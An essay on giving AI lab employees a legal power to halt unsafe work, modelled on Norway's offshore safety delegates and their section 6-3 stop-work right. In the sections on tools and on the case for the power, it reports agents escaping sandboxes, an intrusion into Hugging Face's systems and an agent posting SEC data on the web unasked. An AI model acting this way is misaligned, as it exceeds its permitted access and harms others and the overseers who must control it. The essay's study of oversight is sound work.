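# A legal power for AI company employees to stop unsafe work, on the model of Norway's offshore safety delegates

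## What a stop-work power is and what it would have to stop in an AI lab

A stop-work power is a designated person's legal right to halt other people's work until an authority has ruled on it. In Norway, this power belongs to safety delegates (*verneombud*, sometimes translated as "safety representatives"), employees whom their colleagues elect to look after health and safety at work. A delegate on an offshore oil installation who sees an immediate danger to life or health can stop a drilling or lifting operation on the spot. The company may not restart it until the delegate accepts a solution or the offshore regulator, Havtil, rules that work may resume.

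No frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, is known to have a comparable legal role. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can object to a decision, report it or resign, but executives and the companies' own review bodies make the decision. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counted two halts in three months at OpenAI, and both times the company stopped its own work. It is an open question whether a law could usefully let an employee call such a halt against the company's wishes. Answering it requires defining the power carefully, because weaker arrangements have similar names, and knowing roughly how a lab makes a model, because it is not obvious what "the work" is when most of it happens inside a data centre.

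### Stopping, refusing and reporting

A rigger on an oil platform who thinks it unsafe for a crane to swing a heavy load over a live gas line may have a *right to refuse*, which is legal protection from being punished by an employer for declining to do a dangerous task oneself. But the right covers only the rigger's own labour, so the lift may still go ahead with another worker, though countries differ on when an employer may reassign the job. The equivalent at an AI company, if the law covered such a case at all, would be an engineer declining to launch a computation that a colleague could launch a minute later.

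Some industrial employers have a *company stop-work policy*, often called "stop work authority", under which any worker at any level may stop the whole crew's work. Unless a law requires managers to uphold the policy, they can change it or overlook breaches, such as a supervisor restarting a crane five minutes after a worker stopped the job.

A safety delegate uses the *stop-work power* by demanding a halt from whoever is responsible for the operation. Under Havtil's *§ 35 Right of the responsible safety delegate to stop dangerous work*, the operation must then stop immediately unless the delegate accepts alternative measures. Arbeidstilsynet's *Safety Representative*, the labour inspectorate's guidance for workplaces on land, gives the clearest account of how a halt ends. If the delegate and the employer agree on a fix, work resumes and they don't need to call the inspectorate. If they cannot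 agree, one of them calls the inspectorate, and work stays stopped until it rules. Even the senior safety delegate, who coordinates the others, cannot overrule a colleague's stop.

*Whistleblower protection* protects workers from retaliation but doesn't stop the work. After a worker reports an unsafe crane to the regulator, the crane can keep lifting loads. California's SB 53, an AI law signed in September 2025, includes this protection, according to AIWI, a group that points AI company insiders to legal counsel.

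| | Who holds it | Whom it binds | How long it lasts | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate's stop-work power (Norway) | An employee whom colleagues elect for two years | The employer and everyone on the halted job | Until delegate and employer agree on a fix, or the authority rules | The authority, but not the employer |
| Right to refuse | Any worker, for their own tasks | The employer, who may not punish the refusal | Usually until the danger is gone or an official finds the refusal unfounded | Usually an inspector or a court |
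| Company stop-work policy | Whomever the employer names, often all staff | Staff, as far as the employer enforces it | Until management is satisfied | Management |
| Whistleblower protection | A person who reports a danger or a breach | The employer, who may not retaliate | It protects the person and leaves the work running | There is no halt to overrule |

The delegate's place in the company matters as much as the power to stop work. Havtil's *Roles in HSE work* distinguishes delegates, who protect the workforce's interests in health and safety, from union officials, who support their own members on working conditions generally. Arbeidstilsynet says the delegate cannot be the employer or anyone who runs the business on the employer's behalf, and advises against electing supervisors.

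The closest thing to a safety delegate in an AI company is on the management side. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, designates a member of staff as Responsible Scaling Officer to approve relevant decisions on developing and deploying models. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors. The company brought five versions of the policy into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The first dropped an earlier commitment to hold the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever competitors did.

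Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously and to more than one recipient. The company promises to investigate promptly and to protect them from retaliation. If a report proves true and involves a material safety risk, the board is told. This is the company's own version of whistleblower protection, and a report does not automatically suspend the work during the investigation.

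### What there is to halt

The AI models at issue are neural networks whose behaviour depends on many billions of numbers, called weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. For a stop-work power, it helps to split the research stage in two, because running a computation and letting a model act on other computers are separate decisions, and stopping one is different from stopping the other.

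Making a model begins with a training run, a computation lasting days to months in which the model acquires its abilities. Thousands of specialised chips process text and other data, and after each batch the software adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions slightly. In later phases the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and the software reinforces whatever led to success. At intervals the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights.

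Companies differ in who may start or continue such a run. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the company's risk reports and on the development plans that follow. The board and the trust normally learn of the decision afterwards, and must approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. Since April 2026 the policy has also made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit.

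Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. The framework dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI still described it as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). It sets two thresholds of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches "High", but it also requires them during development only if the model reaches "Critical".

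Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly allows further development of a model with dangerous capabilities only if its weights have adequate security against theft. Google checks its other safeguards, such as monitoring how the model behaves, only when it wants to deploy the model.

Engineers can halt a training run simply by saving a checkpoint, which stores the model's weights, and ending the job. The chips then sit idle or take on other work, while the company keeps paying for the data centre. If the run later resumes from the checkpoint, the company has lost time and money but little of the training. It may also decide not to resume. After OpenAI's September 2026 pause, the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that the company would not restart the run in which the trouble had occurred, but would begin a new one with more measures to keep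 the model on its assigned task.

### Tools and network access

A model on its own only produces output. It can act once staff connect it to tools such as a web browser, a command line or a set of passwords. A model that uses such tools to work through a task is called an agent. Labs supply tools in tests and in the later phases of training, generally inside a sandbox, a walled-off computing environment meant to keep the agent off the open internet.

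AI models have sometimes escaped their sandboxes. OpenAI's first pause came in July, after a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath 2026) connected the halt in frontier training with an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox. In September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and was also reviewing incidents in which agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon reported that in one of these incidents, an agent took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked.

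Decisions about access are probably the hardest to trace to a particular person. Engineers tend to make them while setting up a training environment or a test, well below the level at which executives sign off a risk report. One engineer may make many in a week.

A halt here means ending the agents' sessions, revoking their passwords and cutting the network connection. This leaves the model intact, and training that involves no tools could continue. OpenAI's September pause was broader. According to 北京商报, it covered training, evaluation and any use of the newest models with tools, while ChatGPT and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models kept running. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic responded more narrowly to its own incidents, freezing the configuration of some training environments and pausing training it considered non-essential.

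Norwegian delegates also have to decide how much work to stop, though on a smaller scale. Arbeidstilsynet gives the example of unsafe work on a roof, where calling the workers down is enough and safe work elsewhere on the site may continue. In a lab, the work to stop might be one agent, one training run or every run on the newest generation of models.

### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, often long before releasing it to the public and sometimes instead of releasing it. Staff use the model to write code, analyse experiments or carry out research with little supervision. Outsiders may not know that this use has begun.

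Google treats an internal deployment as "high-risk" when employees use a model for purposes that could enable severe harm, such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating AI research. If the model has reached the relevant capability levels, Google's "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before such a deployment. If a model's only flagged danger is misuse by outsiders, such as help with a cyberattack, Google requires this finding before external release but not before internal use.

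Anthropic can start using a model internally before it publishes an analysis of the risks. It allows itself 30 days to publish one after determining that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than its predecessors, either through misaligned behaviour or by automating research. In later risk reports, the company reviews internal deployment decisions made between reports and assesses whether they still appear reasonable.

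The company halts an internal deployment by withdrawing employees' access to the model and shutting down whatever the model is running. Staff go back to an older model. The code the newer model has already written and the results of its experiments stay in the company's systems unless someone finds and removes them.

### Public release

Release decisions have the most visible gatekeepers. At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). At Anthropic, the same two officers who decide on development also decide on release. OpenAI's leadership decides with advice from its Safety Advisory Group, though the board's safety committee may have a veto. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, wrote that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release.

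A halt before release is a delay. The weights stay where they are, and customers keep the model they had. OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in this way on 28 September 2026. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns, and the company decided to act on them. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

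After release, the effect of a halt depends on how the public gets access to the model. If it runs on the company's own servers, the company can switch it off for everyone, though this will break whatever customers have built on it. If the company has published the weights for anyone to download, it can take down the download page, but copies people have already downloaded will keep working.

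## How Norwegian law lets an offshore safety delegate halt work

The safety delegate's power to stop work comes from the three short paragraphs of section 6-3 of the Working Environment Act, Norway's general law on health, safety and conditions of employment. For oil and gas installations, section 35 of the Framework Regulations adds a procedure. Other parts of the act provide much of what makes the power usable, such as paid training and protection from employer retaliation.

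### Section 6-3, clause by clause

According to the English translation in Arbeidstilsynet's *Section 6-3. The safety representative's right to halt dangerous work*, a delegate may halt work if he or she "considers" that employees' life or health is in immediate danger and that other means cannot avert it. The decision rests on the delegate's own judgement, so the delegate does not have to prove the danger first or persuade a manager that it exists.

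This condition is the immediate-danger test. In Arbeidstilsynet's guidance, "immediate" means the danger is present in the moment, as when someone uses a saw without its guard. The illness or injury can come much later if a short exposure is enough to cause it. A delegate who suspects asbestos in the rubble may therefore stop a demolition job until the employer has measured it, even though asbestos disease takes years to appear. A delegate may also stop work where staff face threats or violence and the employer's precautions look inadequate.

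The other half of the test is that nothing else can avert the danger. Hammer (2021), the senior safety delegate for a Norwegian municipality, quotes the original wording, which includes the word *straks*, "at once". The English translation omits it, which makes the test look harder to meet than it is. Under the Norwegian wording, the delegate may stop the work even if the employer could fix the problem by next week.

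Hammer's own case involved that kind of delay. In October 2021, labour inspectors visited a school where some rooms were already shut, and told staff to expect a report in about a week and a half. Hammer thought this was too slow and, after an emergency meeting, announced that several more rooms would close because the health risk to people in them was too great.

The delegate may halt only as much work as they consider necessary to avert the danger. The delegate therefore makes the first decision on how much work stops, and the employer cannot unilaterally reduce the halt.

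Section 6-3 sets no deadline for the authority's decision and no expiry date for the halt, so an employer cannot wait it out. The option of ending a halt by agreement comes from Arbeidstilsynet's guidance, not from the section.

The delegate must tell the employer without delay about the halt and the reason for it. The employer can then start fixing the problem or dispute that there is a danger.

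The delegate is not liable for any loss the company suffers because of the halt, even if the delegate overestimated the risk and the halt turns out to have been unnecessary. This protection doesn't cover halts made for reasons other than danger to life or health. Arbeidstilsynet gives the example of a delegate who stops work to protest against a measure that involves no such danger, and who may then have to pay damages.

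### What changes offshore

Under Section 35, a delegate on an oil installation demands that the person responsible for the operation stop the work, rather than shutting it down personally. That person can avoid a stop only by offering an alternative that the delegate accepts.

A crew cannot simply walk away from a well under pressure. Petroleumstilsynet's *Veiledning til rammeforskriften*, the 2019 guidance that Havtil issued under its former name, explains that the person in charge of the operation must carry out the stop, following established procedures, because a wrongly used stop can have very large consequences.

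According to Petroleumstilsynet, the "responsible" delegate, who may demand that work stop, is normally the delegate for the affected safety area. Every installation has several such areas, each with its own delegate. If the danger affects several areas or everyone on board, the responsible delegate is the senior safety delegate.

Offshore, unlike on land, the regulator should learn of a delegate's demand to stop dangerous work even if the delegate and the employer settle the matter. Havtil's *Notification and reporting of hazard and accident situations to the supervisory authorities* lists such a demand among the events that call for notification, along with preparing an evacuation. The operator, the company that runs the field, must notify the regulator.

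Havtil can also act without a delegate. According to its *What happens when regulations are breached*, Havtil can order a company to correct a serious breach, fine the company for not complying, and in acute cases order it to halt an activity immediately. If Havtil agrees with a delegate's stop, it could therefore follow up with its own order.

### A hypothetical crane lift in rising wind

Suppose a crane on a fixed platform is lifting containers from a supply ship to the deck while the wind rises. A deckhand sees a container swing towards two colleagues waiting to unhook it.

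Arbeidstilsynet's *Act relating to the working environment, working hours and employment protection, etc* already requires workers like the deckhand to tell the employer and the safety delegate about a danger they cannot fix themselves. They must also interrupt work they believe cannot continue without danger to life or health. This second duty is broader than the delegate's power in one respect, because the danger need not be immediate. But when a worker interrupts work under this duty, no rule keeps the crane idle until an authority has ruled.

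The lifting supervisor answers that the wind is still below the crane's limit and that only three containers remain. The deckhand fetches the delegate for the deck area. After watching the next lift, the delegate decides that the gusts put the deck crew in immediate danger and demands a halt. The supervisor offers to steady the loads with guide ropes, but the delegate refuses because the people holding the ropes would have to stand close to the container. If the supervisor had offered to keep everyone out of reach until each container was down, the delegate might have accepted and let the lifting continue.

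The supervisor must now stop the lifting. The crane driver first sets down the hanging container, since leaving it in the air would be more dangerous than finishing that movement. The halt covers only lifting with this crane, so indoor maintenance and drilling at the other end of the platform continue.

The delegate immediately tells the platform manager about the halt and the reason for it, and the operator telephones Havtil. The manager and the delegate then try to agree on conditions for restarting, such as a lower wind limit and an empty deck during lifts. If they agree on these, the crane can start again as soon as the wind is below the new limit.

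If they cannot agree, Havtil has to decide. It would presumably want the wind readings, the crane's specifications and both accounts of the swinging container. It might let the lifting resume, with or without conditions, or keep the crane stopped. The wind may well drop before Havtil decides, and the dispute would then be about the wind limit for future lifts.

Even if Havtil sides with the manager, the delegate owes nothing for the hours the supply ship spent waiting. That protection would not apply if the delegate had never believed in the danger and had halted the work because the crew was angry about a new shift rota.

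### The delegate's position in the company

The delegate in the crane example could defy a supervisor partly because the company did not choose the delegate and cannot remove them. Under Arbeidstilsynet's *Regulations concerning Organisation, Management and Employee Participation*, the employees in each safety area elect a delegate from among themselves, and everyone except the chief executive may vote. If most of the area's employees belong to one union, that union may appoint the delegate instead. If the employees refuse to elect anyone, the employer appoints a delegate for at most two years, which weakens the delegate's independence.

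During the two-year term, neither the employer nor the employees can demand that the delegate step down. The delegate can't resign either, except by leaving the company or moving permanently to another safety area.

A safety area must be small enough for one delegate to have a full overview of it, and a workplace with shifts should generally have a delegate on each shift. Arbeidstilsynet recommends choosing a respected and skilled employee with at least two years in the company. Training normally takes at least 40 hours, but the employer and the employees can agree on less if the risks are low. The employer pays for the training and the delegate's full wages during it, and the delegate may take a course run by a union.

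Delegates keep their ordinary jobs but have a right to the time they need for the role. In principle they decide how much time that is, and they must be able to drop their other work whenever something unforeseen requires them. But when Andersen, Bråten and Huseby (2025) surveyed delegates across Norwegian working life for *Kartlegging av verneombudenes arbeid*, they found that nearly half spent less than two hours on the role in a normal week.

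The regulator, Havtil, found similar problems offshore. Its 2016 review of worker participation in the petroleum industry, *Tilrettelegging for arbeidstakermedvirkning og partssamarbeid i petroleumsvirksomheten*, reported that delegates often had too little time and training, and that companies tended to involve them too late for their views to affect decisions. These problems were common at the companies Havtil had inspected, but it had inspected only some, so the review doesn't show how widespread they were across the industry.

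The employer must keep the delegate informed about accidents, near misses, occupational diseases and workplace measurements. Delegates must keep trade secrets confidential, but they may disclose them when necessary to inform affected employees, or members of the company's own bodies, about a hazard.

Two sets of rules protect the delegate's job. The employer must ensure that the role does not reduce the delegate's income or worsen their terms of employment. The act also bans retaliation against any employee who reports a danger to life or health, and a delegate who gives the employer the reason for a halt is very likely making such a report. Once an employee presents information that gives reason to suspect retaliation, the employer must show that none took place. If the employer cannot show this, the employee can claim compensation without proving that the employer was at fault.

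The act has a slower procedure for dangers that are not immediate. The delegate first warns the employees concerned. If the delegate cannot remove the danger personally, they notify the employer, who must reply. If no one acts within a reasonable time, the delegate notifies the authority or the working environment committee. Companies with at least 30 employees must have this committee. Managers and employees hold equal numbers of seats and take turns chairing it, and the chair breaks ties. The senior safety delegate holds one of the employees' seats.

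To protect life or health, the committee can require the employer to take specific measures by a set date, or to pay for measurements to find out whether a hazard exists. An employer who feels unable to comply must take the matter to the authority. A delegate who cannot halt work over a leaking ventilation system may therefore still get it repaired through the committee, though not immediately.

### From the 1956 act to the 2024 changes

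Andersen and colleagues recount that Norway first wrote safety delegates into law in 1956, in an act that required employers and employees to cooperate on the working environment. Offshore oil exploration began in the following decade, but the act did not generally apply to it. *Vedlegg 2 Rapport fra Petroleumstilsynet Gjennomgaende kommentarer* (Erikstein, 2023) reproduces the regulator's legal history with critical comments from a union's side. According to that history, only the act's chapter on working hours applied offshore from 1967, until the government added a number of other sections in July 1976.

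Public inspectors gained the power to stop offshore work well before the workers' delegates did. In 1969 the Ministry of Industry authorised several agencies, including the labour inspectorate, to halt activity immediately where continuing could seriously endanger life and health.

A fire on the Ekofisk Alpha platform on 1 November 1975 led to the introduction of safety delegates offshore. Three men died when a rescue capsule fell as it was being lowered. The ministry promptly ordered the operator, the American company Phillips Petroleum, to let its workforce elect safety delegates. In Havtil's *When the NCS became Norwegian*, the historian Trude Meland recalls that Phillips's American executives found the order very strange and wondered whether an employee would really be allowed to halt production.

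By then the government had published a draft of the Working Environment Act. The Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *Working Environment Act* records that critics objected in particular to the delegates' power to halt a job, arguing that stopping could sometimes be more dangerous than the work. They had a point, and the present offshore rule partly addresses it by having the person in charge carry out the stop.

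Delegates probably gained the legal right to halt work in 1977, through the act that came out of this dispute. If they had held it since 1956, critics would have had little reason to single it out in a new bill. Andersen and colleagues also date delegates' stronger role and the more detailed rules on their tasks to the 1977 act. According to Hadland's *Offshore safety in Norway to 1990* (2018), the act let delegates halt an operation on their own judgement if they thought it likely to cause an accident.

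Norway extended the act to fixed installations in the summer of 1977. Hadland dates this to 1 July, while Havtil and the Norwegian Petroleum Museum give 24 July. Hadland's date is more plausible because the regulator's legal history cites a royal decree of 24 June 1977 in connection with applying the act's regulations offshore.

The law did not cover floating rigs until much later, because the authorities treated work on them as seafaring. The *Alexander L. Kielland*, a floating accommodation rig, capsized in 1980, before the law was extended, and 123 people died. Havtil's 2016 review dates the extension to 1993. Havtil's later history and Hadland both give 1992, perhaps because the government made the decision that year and it took effect the next.

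A new Working Environment Act in 2005 left the delegate's role unchanged. The changes of 1 January 2024 mainly widened the requirement to have a delegate. It now applies to companies with at least five employees instead of ten, which brought in more than 41,000 additional businesses. Companies also now need a working environment committee once they have 30 employees instead of 50. Delegates' duties now expressly include hired-in workers and contractors who work closely with the company, as well as the psychological and social side of work. Arbeidstilsynet's list of changes to the rules on delegates includes none to section 6-3.

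### What the power does not cover

Section 6-3 concerns danger to employees. If a chemical plant vented toxic gas towards a town while its own staff were safe indoors, the delegate would have good reason to raise the alarm but no ground under section 6-3 to halt the plant. According to Petroleumstilsynet's guidance, the Framework Regulations as a whole protect the environment and economic assets as well as people, but section 35 takes its grounds for a halt from section 6-3. The delegate therefore could not halt work over an oil spill that threatened only seabirds, which would be a matter for Havtil and the pollution authorities.

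A law that copied the Norwegian wording would leave a serious gap at an AI lab. A model might harm people outside the company, for example by helping a stranger carry out a cyberattack, without endangering the engineers who trained it. Their delegate would then be unable to stop its release.

Arbeidstilsynet says a delegate also may not halt work that causes disease only after long exposure, because there is time to prevent the disease in other ways. These diseases can still be serious. Erikstein's document comes from the work of a government-appointed commission on compensation for early oil workers whose health may have suffered from exposure to chemicals.

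A delegate also cannot veto a business decision as such. The employer must consult the delegate on plans that affect the working environment, and the committee must consider plans for new machinery or reorganisation. But Havtil's 2016 review describes Norwegian labour law as resting on the employer's right to manage, and the employer makes the final decision if it has followed the rules. A company may cut its maintenance budget over the delegate's objections. If the cut later leaves a crane with a worn brake, the delegate can stop the crane but cannot reverse the cut.

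## The case for giving AI lab employees the power

No one appears to have published a complete argument for giving AI lab employees a legal stop-work power. Parts of one turn up in open letters from lab staff, in a blueprint for a government-run AI project and in forum discussions about how a lab would ever bring itself to stop. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Staff who work directly with a model see signs of danger before outsiders do.
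2. Managers face competitive pressure to continue, even when staff warn them.
3. Speaking up does not stop a training run that is already under way.
4. A power that comes from law survives a change of management or company policy.
5. A temporary halt with outside review is a small intrusion on the employer, compared with the harm it could prevent.
6. So the law should let a representative of the staff halt dangerous work until an outside authority rules on it.

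Premises 2 to 5 support giving someone other than management the power to stop unsafe work, but that person could just as well be a government inspector. The case for choosing an employee depends mostly on premise 1.

### The premises one at a time

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the usual reason for the first premise, which is that technical teams work directly with the models and so will be the first to know about a new risk. In a 2024 open letter quoted in The Hill, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that, without effective government oversight, employees are "among the few people" who can hold the companies accountable.

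Outsiders do sometimes notice problems first. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). People can also get used to danger. A commenter on *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, a March 2023 post on the forum LessWrong about what a lab would need in order to stop in time, described trained scientists at a high-security virus laboratory who put off replacing the filters in their protective suits. The anecdote is second-hand, but AI researchers could plausibly grow just as casual about warning signs they see every week.

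Some of the best evidence for the second premise comes from senior people at the labs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment, meaning getting models to act as intended, well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported the remark in September. The same day, Fortune (2026) quoted Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, as saying that the most senior employees are the most concerned. Marks thought companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. On this account, managers understand the danger but expect that stopping alone would hand the lead to someone worse.

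They have some grounds for expecting this. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's model Claude after the company refused the department on safety grounds. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

But managers do sometimes stop work. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, OpenAI reported on 26 August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns by trial and error, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The second premise is therefore too strong if it means that managers never stop, but more plausible if it means that they stop late, since OpenAI's pause came after the attack on Hugging Face.

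The third premise is true almost by definition, because a report does not itself stop the work. It is less clear how much the delay matters. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker rule, under which staff could only request a pause and a compliance team would have to review the request quickly. This might be too slow if a model escaped control within hours or minutes, which Hastings-Woodhouse calls speculative but not thoroughly rebutted. But an employee with the power to stop work would probably be too slow as well, because they would first have to read the logs and find the right person. The power looks most useful against dangers that build up over days, while the company is still discussing a report.

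Anthropic's policy changes illustrate the fourth premise. The company dropped a commitment on acceptable risk in February 2026, which it was free to do because it had made the commitment voluntarily. One commenter on the LessWrong post predicted that almost any company with a strong culture of risk management would turn out to have government regulations behind that culture.

California law already gives oil refinery employees something close to a stop-work power. Under a rule in force since October 2017, cited in *The Law of Stop* (2026), any employee may recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge may order one. Refinery managers cannot abolish this rule by changing company policy.

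The fifth premise is in some tension with the second. If competition is so fierce that no lab dares to stop alone, even a short halt might set a lab back considerably. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the fear that any lab or country that slows alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat. A defender of the role could reply that a lab can resume from a saved checkpoint, so it would lose a few days of chip time and a little of its lead. A law covering every lab in a country would also expose them all to the same risk, though not their foreign rivals.

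That reply only works for short halts, and the Norwegian rule sets no deadline for the authority's decision. During a long pause, according to the LessWrong post, idle staff may worry about losing their jobs, and researchers who disagree with the pause may leave to do the same work somewhere less careful. The size of the intrusion therefore depends largely on how quickly the outside authority can rule.

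### What lab staff have asked for

In the 2024 letter, current and former employees asked for measures that would protect them when they speak but would not stop any work. Engadget listed four requests: no retaliation, an anonymous way to raise concerns, a culture of open criticism, and no agreements that forbid criticism of the company.

Two years later, on 28 July 2026, a much larger group of employees at the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI research might soon be automated and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that research. As Nolan reported, they did not ask any company to slow down now. They also did not ask for new powers for employees.

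The letter had 1,134 signers on the day of publication, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The blogger thezvi counted 1,224 a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Willison put the number at 1,324 by 2 August. thezvi also reproduced a tally from the first evening, in which signers made up 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. These percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn, and the share among researchers is probably higher.

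Managers as well as staff supported the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The signers wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. This is good evidence for premise 2, because some of the signers are under that pressure themselves. But the letter is weak evidence that staff want to stop work at their own company. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signers he had talked to did not want a pause.

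*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, describes further signs of a split between staff and executives. It draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, which is hard to reconcile with Marks's remark that the most senior people worry most. Researchers who knew the possible consequences of releasing these models feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

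OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and noted that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

The report relies on anonymous sources and gives no figure beyond "many employees", so it can't show how common these views are. It is still relevant to premise 1, because staff at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. If the companies did this, outsiders would have even less chance to notice a problem, and employees might be the only people outside management who knew what a model could do. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

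### Who has proposed that employees hold the brake

Very few people have made the case for giving AI lab employees this power. A LessWrong post suggests that everyone in a position of power at a lab, including leading engineers, should treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs. In the comments, a reader noted that in some industries employees at any level can stop unsafe work, and wondered whether top AI labs could do something similar. The reply called this "definitely my dream" but several steps away. The thread then turned to a guideline from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, which asks developers to document when an AI application should be shut down, who would do it and what the outage would cost. The exchange is a few sentences long, and nobody in it proposed a law.

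Another commenter suggested borrowing the role of quality engineer from regulated manufacturing, where these engineers check every change to a product and act as a "continuous veto point". The commenter added that they need a workable set of rules to enforce.

Hastings-Woodhouse has the most developed proposal. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could immediately halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent risk. They would do this through a single point of contact, a senior colleague who serves in rotation and has no dealings with the model, so that the model cannot talk that colleague out of acting. The person who called the halt might have to send the project's compliance and risk teams a written justification within the hour. If the threat looked credible, it would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Before the board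 decided whether to resume the run, the technical team would have to present evidence that resuming was safe.

The obvious objection is that a spy or a disgruntled employee could use the power to hold the project back. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some of this risk but limits it by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour.

This comes close to the Norwegian power, but Hastings-Woodhouse designed it for a single AI project under direct US government control. Such a project would not be racing other American companies, so it would avoid much of the pressure described in premise 2. The staff would not elect anyone, and the project's own board would make the final decision, although its authority would come from Congress.

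Some proposals come close to this idea without adopting it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) calls on every organisation that builds or uses frontier AI to state publicly who inside it can stop a system, rather than just recommend a stop. Its model is the rocket launch, where a single "no-go" from any station holds the countdown. But a company could comply by naming its chief executive, without giving other employees the power to stop anything.

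*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 proposal, relies on many researchers acting together instead of on a legal power. Researchers would pledge to leave work on AI capabilities for some months if enough colleagues at every frontier lab made the same pledge, and their names would stay secret until enough had done so. They could still lose their jobs, and those on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. A delegate with a stop-work power could act without first persuading hundreds of people at rival companies.

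Unions have begun organising at one lab, though over a different issue. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a report by WIRED, described an application two British unions filed on 12 November, seeking a unionisation ballot that would cover roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles. Their reported objection is to military contracts, and the report mentions no demand for a power to halt training.

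Legislators have mostly wanted the government or the companies' leaders to stop unsafe AI work. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency measures if developers were at serious risk of losing control of an advanced model (Tsipursky, 2026, *Why AI Needs Brakes Before It Can Go Faster*). In a September letter, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to slow down together (New York State Assembly, 2026). After the Axios report, Senator Mark Kelly demanded independent examiners inside the companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders demanded a pause in advanced AI development (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*).

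The argument therefore implies giving an elected delegate the legal power to halt work at a private lab, but none of these people has asked for that.

### A sketch of the role

The table sets one possible version beside its two nearest models. The details in the last column are illustrative.

| | Norway, offshore | Hastings-Woodhouse's government project | A delegate at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
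| Who may call a halt | A delegate whom employees elect | Any member of the technical staff | A delegate whom technical staff elect for two years |
| On what ground | Immediate danger to employees | Suspected extreme and imminent risk | Immediate danger to anyone, or a model acting outside its permitted limits |
| What stops | The dangerous operation | A training run | A training run, a model's tools, an internal deployment or a coming release |
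| For how long | Until the two sides agree or the regulator rules | About an hour, then longer with senior approval | Until the two sides agree or the authority rules, with a first ruling due in three days |
| Who reviews it | Havtil | The project's board | An outside authority with technical staff |

Each team that trains, tests or deploys models would have its own delegate, so that the delegate knows the work. Employees who approve training runs or releases could not stand for election. Other employees would bring their concerns to the delegate, much as California refinery workers recommend a shutdown to the operator.

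The ground for a halt is wider than in Norway, to protect people outside the company as well. Even "immediate danger to anyone" would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which threatened nobody's life. "Acting outside its permitted limits" would cover it, and a delegate can check for that in the logs.

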